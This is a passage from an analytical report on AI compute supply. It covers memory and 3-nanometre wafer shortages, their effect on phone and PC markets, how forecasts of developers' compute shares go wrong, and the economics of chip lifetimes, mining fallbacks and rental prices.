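| 10% | 1.4 billion | 0.35 to 0.46 billion | 8% to 11% |
| 25% | 3.5 billion | 0.9 to 1.2 billion | 20% to 26% |
| 50% | 6.9 billion | 1.7 to 2.3 billion | 39% to 52% |

A 10% fall would in theory free about twice the memory needed for 700,000 more Rubins, but much of it was already expected to go to other uses. Samsung had spoken publicly about weak consumer demand several times, and Chiam and colleagues believe that memory makers' plans for 2026 already assumed a fall of 10% to 15%. AI servers also need more ordinary memory. Each main processor in a Rubin rack comes with 1,536 gigabytes, three times as much as in the previous generation.

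Prices also discouraged memory makers from converting more wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. HBM used to be clearly more profitable, but buyers had agreed HBM prices for 2026 in advance, and the price of ordinary DRAM then rose so fast that its margins matched or overtook those on HBM. A maker that converted another wafer to HBM at the contract price would have earned little more than it did from ordinary DRAM, or even less. AI chip designers would have to pay more to get additional HBM, and Chiam and colleagues expected this to show mainly in the negotiations over 2027 prices.

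### Phones, PCs and gaming cards

In *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), the market research firm IDC attributed the shortage of ordinary memory to AI data centres. Over the following year, IDC repeatedly lowered its forecasts for consumer devices. The February figures below come from IDC (2026) and Lamba's *Smartphone market set for biggest-ever decline in 2026 on memory price surge* (2026), and the May figures come from IDC (2026). Android Authority reported the December forecast in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

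| Date of forecast | Phone shipments, 2026 | Phone shipments, 2027 | Average phone price, 2026 | PC shipments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | −12.9% | +1.9% | +14% | −11.3% |
| May 2026 | −13.9% | −1.1% | – | – |
| December 2026 | About −14% | A further fall | About +29% | About −14% |

The forecast for the number of phones hardly changed after February, but the expected price increase doubled. Phone makers passed on the cost of memory and moved towards more expensive models. The same happened with PCs. In February IDC expected PC revenue to rise by 1.6% while shipments fell by 11.3%, which implies the average PC would cost about 15% more.

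AI did not cause the whole decline. By May, IDC still called the memory shortage the main cause of the fall in phone shipments, but no longer the only one. Even so, the fall of around 14%, in a market of more than a billion phones, is the largest effect AI demand has had so far on any other use of computing hardware.

Cheap phones were affected most, because memory makes up a larger share of their cost. In February IDC thought phones under $100, a segment of 171 million devices, would become permanently uneconomical. By December it expected makers to ship about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

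This pattern weakens the case for the 25% scenario. Cheap phones use older, simpler processors, while 3-nanometre chips go into expensive models from companies such as Apple, which IDC considered better placed to get through the shortage. A 14% fall in all phone shipments therefore probably frees much less than 14% of the 3-nanometre wafers. It also frees less than 14% of the memory used in phones, because cheap phones have less memory than expensive ones. The 5% scenario, worth 2% to 3% of a year's AI chip sales, looks closer to what falling phone sales alone could free. Phone makers also free 3-nanometre capacity when they move their best models to TSMC's newer 2-nanometre process, and this accounts for part of AI's projected jump to 86% in 2027.

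Gaming cards lost out in the same way as phones. They do not use HBM, but the companies that make HBM also make the memory they do use. Nvidia has warned that short supply will hold back its gaming business, and RTX 5090s already cost far more than at launch.

### How quickly factories can switch

A wafer that TSMC moves from phones to AI takes months to become a working accelerator. In its March estimate, Epoch AI assumed that TSMC makes the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and that packaging starts about eight weeks before. The HBM must be ready when packaging starts. On these assumptions, a die made in mid-March would ship in early July. If installation takes the few weeks to three months that CoreWeave has reported, the chip would be in use between late July and October. The later version of the estimate shortens the 16 weeks to about ten, but it counts from when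 the wafer is finished, so the time the wafer spends in the factory is additional.

Adding capacity takes years, because a company has to build a cleanroom, the dust-free space in which chips are made, before installing machines. TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT came out, and Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to remain unable to meet demand until about 2028. Memory makers are also short of cleanroom space. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the American policy institute CNAS, said chip production was limiting the growth of AI compute in 2026 for the same reason.

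In the meantime, TSMC is getting more output from its existing factories. It moves some production steps for 3-nanometre wafers to other plants, and Chiam and colleagues expected it to run above its nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. Customers who cannot get enough wafers can also turn to Samsung or Intel, although both trail TSMC technically. Samsung and TSMC will each make some of Tesla's AI chips, and Samsung has entered the supply chain for Nvidia's data-centre products.

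Contracts slow the shift of factory capacity between products. Phone makers hold agreed shares of TSMC's output, and AI chip designers can get more 3-nanometre wafers in the short run only if another customer gives some up. In memory, supply agreements and fixed AI orders take up about half of available capacity, according to the IDC forecast that Android Authority reported in December. Phone and PC makers therefore compete for the other half. If AI demand fell suddenly, they would not get the committed capacity back until the agreements ended or the buyers cancelled.

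After 2027, the 3-nanometre lines have little capacity left to shift to AI chips. If AI chips take 86% of the lines' output, taking the rest would increase AI chip production by at most about a sixth. Further growth would have to come from new plants, better chip designs or the 2-nanometre lines, where phone chips are again the first to be made.

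## How shifting capacity changes forecasts of compute growth

A factory line that switches from phone parts to AI parts keeps making AI parts, but the switch speeds up growth in AI output only in the year it happens. Similarly, converting a bitcoin mine into a data centre or taking over a rival's chips raises someone's compute only once. Forecasts go wrong when they treat these one-time increases as yearly growth rates.

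### One user's compute

One user's compute is the product of three numbers:

C = S × a × u

S is the total stock of accelerators, for example in H100-equivalents. The share of that stock doing AI work is a, and the user's share of the AI compute is u. The equation is true by definition, so it predicts nothing on its own. It is useful because the growth factors multiply in the same way:

growth of C = growth of S × growth of a × growth of u

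Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, from 0.39 million to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Over the same year, the stock of AI chips sold grew 2.9-fold, from about 7 million to 20 million, and OpenAI's share of that stock rose 1.6-fold, from 5.5% to 8.7%. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add, the larger share accounts for about 30% of the growth (ln 1.6 ÷ ln 4.5) and the larger stock for the other 70%.

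S can grow for as long as factories and power supplies do, but a and u cannot exceed 100%. In Epoch AI's count, a is already close to 100%, because the count leaves out gaming cards and few of the chips it includes are used for anything but AI. A developer whose compute grows faster than the stock is therefore almost always taking a larger share of AI compute, leaving less for other companies.

### Four times a year in a world that triples

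Epoch AI worked through a simple case in May 2026. Two developers, roughly OpenAI and Anthropic, together start with 20% of the world's AI compute. Their compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's had been doing, while the world's stock triples. Their share therefore grows by a factor of 4/3 a year, so it doubles in about 2.4 years and reaches 84% after five. The table sets the world's starting stock at 100. Its last column shows the fraction of each year's new capacity that the two developers must get to keep quadrupling their compute, assuming that nobody scraps any chips.

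| Year | World | Two developers | Everyone else | Developers' share | Developers' share of new capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% | – |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 220 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 580 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 1,420 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 2,980 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 3,820 | 84% | 95% |

In the sixth year the developers would need 81,920 units, but the world would have only 72,900. Even if they took every chip on Earth, they could grow only 3.6-fold that year, and after that they could grow no faster than the world's total compute. In practice they would slow down earlier. In the fifth year everyone else's compute grows by 28%, after growing 2.1-fold the year before, and Google, Meta and the smaller AI companies seem unlikely to accept that while demand is rising.

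The last column matters most because contracts tie up most existing chips and a developer gains share mainly by buying new ones. In an August 2026 interview with Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, the interviewer put the laboratories' current share of new compute at a third, which falls between the table's figures for the first and second years.

Patel expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028. In The AI Corner's summary of the argument, the world's AI capacity in gigawatts doubles every year while the two companies' capacity triples. According to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. The world had roughly 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, of which OpenAI and Anthropic had about 3.3 between them. The additions would bring the world total to 180 gigawatts,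 and tripling for three years would bring the two companies to 89, or about half. Most of their chips would be new and do several times more work per watt than old ones, so half of the power could well provide most of the compute.

The difficulty is in the final year, 2028, when going from 30 to 89 gigawatts would take 85% of all the AI power that comes into use. As of spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also planned for less than the 30 gigawatts that tripling would give in 2027. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expected a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts that year, and an OpenAI memo put Anthropic's plan at seven to eight by the end of 2027. If OpenAI's figure is 12, the total is about 20. Anthropic has since signed more contracts, so its figure is probably out of date, but Patel's conclusion depends on both companies exceeding those plans.

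### Which input matters most

The time until the two developers would need the whole world's compute depends on their starting share and on the ratio of the two growth rates. In the table, only one input changes at a time.

| Case | Years until the share doubles | Years until it reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Start at 20%, developers 4×, world 3× | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Start at 15% | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| Start at 25% | 2.4 | 4.8 |
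| Developers grow 3.5× | 4.5 | 10.4 |
| Developers grow 5× | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| World grows 2.5× | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| World grows 3.5× | 5.2 | 12.1 |

Raising or lowering the starting share by a quarter moves the end date by a year or less, while changing the world's growth rate by half a percentage point moves it by two years in one direction and more than six in the other. Epoch AI's work on who uses which chips estimates the starting share reasonably well, but the end date depends on two growth rates that nobody knows to within half a percentage point.

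The latest worldwide measurement is lower than the one in the illustration. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will settle at that rate. Capital spending, however, suggests faster growth. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts the capital spending of Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 118% in a year, whereas Epoch AI had assumed about 70%. Some of the extra money went on more expensive memory rather than more chips, and some pays for capacity that will arrive later. In an earlier interview with Patel, the host calculated that $600 billion, the 2026 spending forecast for the four largest companies, corresponds to nearly 50 gigawatts, far more than they could switch on in a year. Growth of 3× in 2027 is therefore still possible.

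Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that compute spending is growing 3× a year at OpenAI and 4× a year at Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's chips used to improve enough that 3× the spending bought 4× the compute, but chip rents rose in 2026, so the same growth in spending probably bought a smaller increase in compute than before. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

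Once developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's compute, they can keep quadrupling their own each year only if the world's stock quadruples too. If compute per dollar keeps growing about 1.4-fold a year, spending would have to grow 2.9-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.4). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, which Epoch AI takes as a possible level, spending would reach $2.9 trillion in 2028 and about $8 trillion in 2029, the latter being roughly 7% of world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

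The stock of compute would keep growing even if spending levelled off. Suppose the stock has just tripled in a year and spending then stays flat. Better chips still raise additions by 40% a year, so the stock grows 1.9-fold in the next year and 1.7-fold in the year after. A developer used to 4× growth a year would see slower growth, but would still have more than three times as much compute after two years.

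### What each reserve can add

The shifts described in earlier sections are reserves that AI can draw on. To compare them, it helps to ask how long ordinary growth would take to add the same amount. If a reserve adds a fraction x to a stock that grows by a factor g a year, the answer in years is

t = ln(1 + x) / ln(g)

If compute grows 2.5× a year, a reserve that adds 10% equals 38 days of growth. The table uses this rate for compute and assumes that power doubles each year. The two factory rows compare one year's extra output with the roughly 53 million H100-equivalents that designers will have sold by the end of 2026 if sales grow 2.5-fold.

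| Reserve | Size | Time to move | Can AI use it more than once? | Equivalent ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics cards mining coins | About 0.3% of running AI compute | Minutes | Only if cards go back to mining first | 1 to 2 days |
| Bitcoin-mining sites | 3.4 gigawatts likely, 17 at the very most | Nine months to three years | No, leases last 10 to 15 years | 2 months of growth in power, 8 at most |
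| Chips of AI users outside the five big developers | About 10 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Hours to five years, by contract | No, and the world total stays the same | 13 months of growth for the five, none for the world |
| 3-nanometre wafers ordered for phones | 0.7 to 6.2 million H100-equivalents a year | Six months or more | No, although the extra output continues | 5 days to 6 weeks |
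| Memory wafers for phones and PCs | 8% to 26% more HBM | Several months | No, although the extra output continues | 3 weeks to 2 months |

The range in each factory row covers mild to severe falls in phone and PC demand. The memory row also assumes that HBM is the only limit on chip production.

Other AI users' chips are by far the largest reserve, but only for a developer. If the five developers took every running chip, their compute would grow 2.6-fold, once. They could not get all of it, because Google and Meta need part of it for their other products and long contracts cover much of the rest. The remainder is also split into small pieces. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) estimates that video generation, one of the few uses anyone has sized, needs about 72,600 GPUs in 2026. If all of these are H100s, as the paper assumes, the whole industry uses less than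 half a percent of running compute. An AI company that outbid every video service in the world would still get fewer than 100,000 chips.

Drawing on a factory reserve raises growth in the first year but can slightly lower it in the next. Suppose TSMC had moved a quarter of the phone makers' 3-nanometre wafers to Rubin chips in 2026. The stock would have grown 2.96-fold that year, from 20 million to 59 million H100-equivalents, instead of 2.65-fold. If the line made the same 6.2 million extra H100-equivalents in 2027, the stock would grow 2.50-fold that year, compared with 2.56-fold without the shift. The stock would still be larger than without the shift, but its growth would be measured from a larger base.

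AI has already used up a good part of the factories' spare capacity. Second Thoughts attributes the speed of the boom partly to this slack and expects some of it to run out. It puts the growth this allowed in AI capacity at a thousandfold since the start of 2022. That looks much too high, because Epoch AI's long-run rate of 3.3× a year gives less than 200-fold over the same period.

### Five ways to go wrong

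Most mistakes about shifting capacity in compute forecasts come from assuming that the share of capacity going to one use is fixed or can rise forever.

Extending a developer's own compute trend can give a forecast far above what the developer plans, even when the data are good and growth has been steady. OpenAI's compute quadrupled each year to the end of 2025. At that rate, it would have 1.8 billion H100-equivalents at the end of 2030, over 90% of the world's stock if that stock grows 2.5× a year. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* that an OpenAI memo gave a goal of 30 gigawatts by 2030, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means the end of 2030, OpenAI's power capacity would grow 1.7-fold a year, after previously tripling each year. If chips do a third more computation per watt each year, 30 gigawatts would support about 116 million H100-equivalents,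 a fifteenth of the extrapolated figure.

The opposite mistake is to hold shares of compute fixed when prices change. A forecast that assumed SpaceXAI would use all its own chips would have been far too high by May 2026, when SpaceXAI leased Anthropic a site with 45% as much compute as SpaceXAI had used at the end of 2025. Rents had been rising for half a year, which was a reason to expect some company to lease out capacity, though not enough to predict which one. Prices also affect where new chips go. In the earlier example, a 30% rise in one use's return raised its share of compute from 50% to 59% while the total stock tripled. A forecaster who kept the share at 50% would have underestimated compute in that use by 15%.

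A third mistake is to count the Bitcoin network's computing power as potential AI compute, when AI can take over only the network's electricity. At the end of September 2026 the network's machines made 941 × 10¹⁸ guesses a second. If each guess counts as 3,000 simple operations, an illustrative figure, the network does as many operations a second as 1.4 billion H100s, about 70 times as many as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. A forecast has to start instead from the gigawatts the network uses, then account for the AI chips that somebody would still have to buy.

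Double counting is harder to spot. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The five big developers used about 31% of all the AI chips sold by then. The two figures add up to 102% because a chip that Microsoft owns and OpenAI rents is in both. Epoch AI avoids this in its estimates of users by leaving out chips that a parent company rents to others, so the TPUs that Anthropic rents from Google do not also count for DeepMind. Announced data-centre capacity can be counted more than once too. Core Scientific leases buildings to CoreWeave, which rents chips to developers, so Core Scientific, CoreWeave and a developer can all quote the same megawatts. A forecaster can also double count capacity shifted from other uses by adding it to a trend that already includes it. The 2.5-fold growth in chip sales since 2024 includes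 the wafers that factories moved over from other products, so adding phone wafers to that trend counts them twice unless the shift becomes larger than it has been.

Finally, extra chips can't make up for a shortage of power, or extra power for a shortage of chips. The compute that starts running in a year is therefore the smaller of the chips available and the chips that the new power can support. Suppose designers sell 33 million H100-equivalents in a year, which would need about 28 gigawatts. The table shows, in millions of H100-equivalents, how many could start running if all 3.4 gigawatts of likely mine conversions came online that year, or if factories made 6.2 million more from phone wafers. It treats all the chips as Blackwells.

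| New power from other sources | No reserve | Mines only | Phone wafers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 gigawatts | 23.6 | 27.6 | 23.6 | 27.6 |
| 35 gigawatts | 33.0 | 33.0 | 39.2 | 39.2 |

With 20 gigawatts of data-centre power, power limits the number of running chips, so shifting wafers to AI adds none. With 35 gigawatts, chip supply is the limit, so converting cryptocurrency mines adds none. Adding the two reserves together would wrongly predict 10 million more running chips in either case. Logic wafers and memory limit chip production in the same way, so more of one doesn't increase output when the other is in short supply.

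### How published forecasts treat allocation

*AI and Compute*, published by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI in 2018, reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. This was more than elevenfold growth a year, much faster than chips were improving. Replies on the research site AI Impacts the same year pointed out that growing budgets explained much of the trend and could not keep growing that fast for long. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how quickly AI might advance, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, includes such a limit. In the model, the share of the world's AI compute that goes into the largest training run rises as investors take notice, then stops at a ceiling.

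If final training runs took about 5% of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and OpenAI had 11% of the world's compute in operation, all of its final runs together used about half a percent of the world's compute. In principle, reallocation alone could make a single run more than a hundred times larger, but the chips would have to be in a few well-connected clusters, and most of them are not.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), written as part of the AI 2027 scenario, is the most detailed of the recent forecasts and follows the identity closely. It projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow 2.25× a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. Of this, 1.35× comes from better chips and 1.65× from making more of them. The leading developer's share grows about 1.5× a year, so its compute grows 3.4×. Dean uses OpenAI as a proxy for the leader. The table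 compares these assumptions with later estimates from Epoch AI and others. Where Dean gives only start and end values, the table's 2025 value assumes steady growth between them. Shares of world compute are shares of all chips sold, as in Dean's forecast.

| Quantity | Dean's assumption | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| OpenAI's share of it | 5% at the end of 2024, 20% at the end of 2027, so 8% at the end of 2025 | 9% |
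| Share of the five big developers | 21%, then 65%, so 31% at the end of 2025 | 31% |
| DeepMind's part of Google's compute | 30% in 2024, 90% at the end of 2027 | 46% at the end of 2025 |
| Meta's AI laboratory's part of Meta's compute | 30% in 2024, 80% at the end of 2027 | 52% at the end of 2025 |
| AI's part of advanced logic wafers | At most 3% in 2023, at most about 40% by 2027 | 10% to 12% in 2025 |
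| Leader's compute that serves customers | 33% in 2024, 30% in 2025 | 26%, then about half |

This is very good for a forecast made in April 2025, particularly on concentration, where assuming constant shares would have been easy. The agreement on the five developers' joint share is partly luck, because Epoch AI's ranges for DeepMind and Meta are so wide.

The weak points in Dean's forecast are all about how companies allocate their compute. Dean assumed that xAI would use all the compute it owned and reach 12% of the world's by the end of 2027. Instead the company, now SpaceXAI, began renting compute to others. Dean's forecast that DeepMind would have 90% of Google's compute also looks out of reach. Google has said that just over half of its machine-learning compute will go to its cloud business in 2026. If DeepMind's models account for 35% of the cloud half, as Epoch AI guesses, DeepMind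 would have only about two thirds of Google's compute even if it took all of the other half. For DeepMind to reach 90%, Google would have to give up most of its rental business.

Dean also expected the leading company to reduce the share of its compute serving customers to 13% by late 2027, as automated research became a better use for the chips. OpenAI instead increased the share of its compute serving customers in 2025. Anthropic shifted compute towards research in 2026, but its two-thirds share for research and internal use is still well below Dean's forecast for late 2027.

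Dean correctly predicted that packaging and memory would limit chip production in 2025, and wrote that wafers were very unlikely to be a limit before the end of 2027. But by March 2026 SemiAnalysis was describing a shortage of 3-nanometre wafers. Dean had counted the 5- and 3-nanometre lines together, and AI's share of their combined capacity was low. However, chip designers all moved to the newer process at the same time, and the 5-nanometre lines could not make the new chips. Dean did expect wafers to slow the growth of chip production to about 1.25× a year after 2027, as one would expect if AI can take over capacity from other uses only once.

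Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, use Dean's numbers to predict how many AI models will pass the size thresholds in regulation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They expect 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. They assume that total AI compute grows 4.1× a year, which is a weighted average of two rates. Dean's 3.4× gets three times the weight of the other rate, 6.3×, which is the yearly growth from 2017 to 2023 in the total computation used to train notable models.

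Both rates include growth in a share. Kumar and Manning describe Dean's factor of 1.5 as growth in the share of the world's chips that does AI work, a in the identity above. In Dean's forecast it is growth in the leading company's share, u, and AI compute as a whole grows only 2.25×. Using 2.25× would lower the average to 3.3× and, over four years of growth, reduce total compute in 2028 by a factor of about 2.6. The error matters less than this suggests, since the notable models come mostly from the big developers, whose joint share grows at nearly the same pace as the leader's in Dean's forecast. But their share cannot keep growing at that pace through 2028, when they would need about 95% of the world's AI compute.

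The 6.3× growth figure covers only training compute. Kumar and Manning apply it to all AI compute, assuming that the split between training and inference stayed roughly constant from 2017 to 2023. They had little evidence to check this assumption against. If training's share rose in those years, total AI compute grew more slowly than 6.3×. If it fell, total compute grew faster.

Kumar and Manning assume that training publicly released models takes 40% of compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. A constant share doesn't affect the growth rate, so the split slows growth in their forecast only once, when the drop from 40% to 30% makes training compute a quarter lower than it would otherwise be. The size of the share does matter when training compute is calculated from total AI compute. At OpenAI in 2024, final training runs took 9.6% of a research budget that was itself about 74% of compute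 spending, or 7% of the total. Estimates of the split vary widely. In Epoch AI's GATE, an economic model of AI automation that Kumar and Manning mention, training takes 90% of compute in 2024 and 70% in 2028, but at OpenAI, research and training together were already down to about half in 2025. Because the split is so uncertain, Kumar and Manning are right to run their forecast with other splits too.

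Some forecasts avoid the question of allocation by predicting only total capacity. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, 2026) extends Epoch AI's figures to about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, by doubling 20 million every nine months. But 20 million was the total at the end of 2025, and doubling it every nine months for three years gives 320 million. These figures are in H100-equivalents, so the number of actual chips would be much smaller.

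Other forecasts take the total as given and assume a share for one use. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, estimates how many AI systems with mind-like traits there could be by multiplying projected chip capacity by a plausible percentage for running them. Chip data cannot supply that percentage, so Shiller also makes a separate estimate from demand, use by use, and compares the two. This is a sensible check for any forecast of compute for a particular purpose, because a share that looks modest can imply more customers than exist.

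Many forecasts share inputs, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects compute by world region up to 2031, draws heavily on Dean's work, as do Kumar and Manning. Dean took the 1.35× factor for better chips from Epoch AI. If Dean's growth rate for the world is too low, as the first two years suggest, the forecasts built on it will tend to be too low as well.

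## How shifting capacity changes investment in data centres

Compute forecasts depend on how much companies will spend on chips and buildings, which depends partly on how much they would lose if AI demand fell short of expectations. An owner whose chips or site have other uses can expect to recover some of the money. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg made this point in an October 2026 interview, saying that if AI works overall, "plenty of other people want all our compute" (quoted in Feeley 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*).

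Suppose a chip costs K and will earn V over its life, after running costs and interest, if AI demand holds up. If demand fails, the owner moves the chip to its next-best use, where it earns F. If the probability that demand holds up is p, buying the chip pays when

pV + (1 − p)F > K, or p > (K − F) / (V − F)

If a chip costs $40,000 and earns $60,000 when demand is strong, a buyer with no fallback use for it must be 67% sure of that demand to break even. A fallback worth $20,000 lowers this to 50%, but one worth $5,000 lowers it only to 64%. Zuckerberg's remark applies to the case where Meta fails but AI succeeds. If AI demand falls everywhere, the fallback's value depends on how many other owners are moving their chips at the same time.

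### Mining as a fallback for chips

AI chips can mine Pearl, and until September 2022 they could have mined Ethereum. The free-entry formula implies that each chip would earn the network's daily payout divided by the number of chips. Basu put Pearl's payout at about $1.6 million a day. Ethereum miners took in $756 million in August 2022, their last full month, according to The Block's *Ethereum miners made $756 million in revenue in August* (2022). That is $24.4 million a day, about 96% of it in new coins. The table shows what each H100-equivalent would earn from these payouts if different fractions of the 16 million running at the end of 2025 were mining.

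| Hourly income per H100-equivalent | 1% of the fleet mines | 10% mines | All of it mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl, spring 2026 | $0.42 | $0.04 | $0.004 |
| Ethereum, August 2022 | $6.35 | $0.64 | $0.06 |

An H100 and its surrounding equipment use about 15 cents of electricity an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Pearl's payout would cover that for about 460,000 chips, or 3% of the fleet, and would leave nothing to pay for the chips. Even Ethereum's payout, at 6 cents an hour per chip, would not have covered the whole fleet's electricity bill.

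The table overstates mining income because it assumes that nobody else is mining. On 14 November 2026, Pearl's network already had the computing power of 139,000 H100s, each earning about $11 a day. If another 160,000 had joined, each would have earned about $5 a day, or 21 cents an hour. Ethereum's miners were making 900 trillion guesses a second, and an H100's memory is fast enough for roughly 360 million a second. So 160,000 H100s would have supplied 6% of the enlarged network and earned 38 cents an hour each, rather than the $6.35 in the table.

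Mining was a better fallback for AI chips in 2022, when the world had perhaps 0.6 million H100-equivalents. By the same calculation, all of them could have joined Ethereum's miners and earned about 33 cents an hour per H100-equivalent, roughly twice the cost of electricity. The stock of AI chips has since grown more than 25-fold, while the mining payouts available to graphics chips have shrunk.

Pearl's payout is also too unstable to support a loan. The coin's price rose from about $0.14 in July to nearly $2.50 on 23 November, according to Edubourse's *Pearl (PEARL)* (2026), which raised the daily payout from roughly $0.16 million to $2.4 million. The price then fell about 19% in the week to 5 December, when AI shares were also falling. One week is little evidence, but people buy Pearl partly as a bet on AI compute, so its price could well fall when AI demand does. A rental company with a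 few hundred idle H100s can still earn something from mining, but a lender valuing hundreds of thousands of them should count that income as close to zero.

### How long an AI chip keeps earning

For most AI chips, the realistic alternative use is other AI work. Developers train on the newest chips, move them to inference when better ones arrive, and leave the oldest to smaller customers and scientific computing. Nvidia cites this sequence when people ask how long its chips last. Investors debate chip lifetimes in terms of depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads a machine's cost over its expected life. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years or $5,000 a year over eight.

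Large technology companies mostly assume that servers last five to six years. In January 2025 Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, which cut that year's depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to Feeley. Amazon shortened its estimate instead. Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

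Bitcoin mining provides a precedent for Burry's complaint. Miners' accounts spread the cost of their machines over five years, although better models made the machines uneconomic after about 16 months, according to *Depreciation* (2025). AI chips should last longer, because electricity is a much smaller part of their cost. Electricity accounts for around 60% of the cost of bitcoin mining on Budish's figures, so a modest gain in the efficiency of new machines can make old ones run at a loss. By contrast, an H100 that rented for $2.35 an hour in March 2026 used about 15 cents of electricity in that hour.

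Wear does not determine how long AI chips stay in use. Google Cloud retired its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after Nvidia launched them (Zeoli, 2026, *How Long Does a GPU Last?*). Zeoli also cites a supercomputing centre in Illinois where staff replaced six cards in about 1,340 card-years of use, or fewer than one in 200 a year. The 9% annual failure rate that critics often quote, based on Meta's report on training Llama 3, counts interruptions to the training run, most of which needed only a restart.

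An owner's return on a chip depends on how long tenants will pay enough to cover its costs. If a $40,000 chip is always rented, depreciation is $0.76 an hour over six years or $1.52 over three. Space and electricity for an H100 add about $0.40 an hour at the median colocation rent. Before interest and staff, the owner therefore needs $1.16 an hour if the chip lasts six years and $1.92 if it lasts three. In October 2025, the rent on a one-year contract was $1.70 an hour, enough to cover these costs over six years but not over three. Five months later it was $2.35, enough for either lifespan.

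In *AI Chip Lifespans*, a post from Princeton's technology-policy centre (CITP), Mihir Kshirsagar accepts that old chips will find buyers but doubts that the buyers will pay enough to justify a life of five or six years. The market for used chips is much smaller than Nvidia's market for new ones, and a new generation arrives before buyers have absorbed the last. Used chips also need power, cooling and expert staff, so the companies able to buy them are largely the ones that want to sell. This last point is the strongest because it would still hold if chips became scarcer or cheaper.

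Kshirsagar's evidence from rents is weaker. H100s rented for $2.10 an hour in December 2025, and Kshirsagar took this to be little more than running costs. But space and power cost only about $0.40 an hour, so the owner probably kept most of the rent even after paying for staff and maintenance.

Kshirsagar also expects Blackwell chips to make H100s uneconomic wherever power is limited, because an owner could earn more from the same power with new chips. At spring 2026 rents, the gain was small. One megawatt runs about 690 H100s, which rented for roughly $1,620 an hour in total, or 478 Blackwells, which rented for about $1,830 at the average price of private B200 deals. Switching would earn the owner about $1.8 million more a year but require about $19 million of chips at $40,000 each. Replacement would pay for itself much sooner if rents fell for old chips but held for new ones.

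### Rents in a shortage and in a glut

Rents for old chips rose in 2026, which many investors took as an answer to the critics. Zuckerberg said in the October interview that an H100 was worth more than a year earlier. Ko reported in the same month that Chase Lochmiller, chief executive of the data-centre company Crusoe, put rents for both A100s and H100s above their launch levels. His claim about H100s does not match hourly prices, which fell from a peak of about $8 in early 2024 to $1.96 in late 2025, then recovered to $2.64 in April 2026, according to *Is AI Computing Power Becoming a Commodity?* by the consultants Belt and Thomas (2026). Lochmiller may have meant long contracts, which tenants were renewing at the rates they had agreed two or three years before.

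Burry replied that a chip earning more than it costs is a sign of scarce memory and power, not of durability. Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Nvidia, AI Infrastructure Expansion Mirroring 1960s Computer Leasing Bubble* also reports his objection to a chart in which Nvidia showed its chips holding their value. The chart projected rental income over an assumed life of eight years instead of using resale prices, so its result depended on the assumption in dispute. Burry has bet on a fall in Nvidia's share price, and Nvidia has the opposite interest, but his objection to the method is sound.

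The formula for the relative rent of H200s and H100s has a counterpart for the whole market. Let ε be the percentage by which tenants increase the hours they rent when the rent falls by 1%. If demand at unchanged rents grows by a factor d in a year and running compute grows by a factor s, then

change in rent per unit of compute = (d / s)^(1/ε)

The table assumes that running compute grows 2.5-fold, the recent growth rate of chip sales.

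| Growth in demand over the year | Change in rent if ε = 1 | Change in rent if ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | +20% | +44% |
| 2.5-fold | 0% | 0% |
| 2-fold | −20% | −36% |
| 1.5-fold | −40% | −64% |
| None | −60% | −84% |

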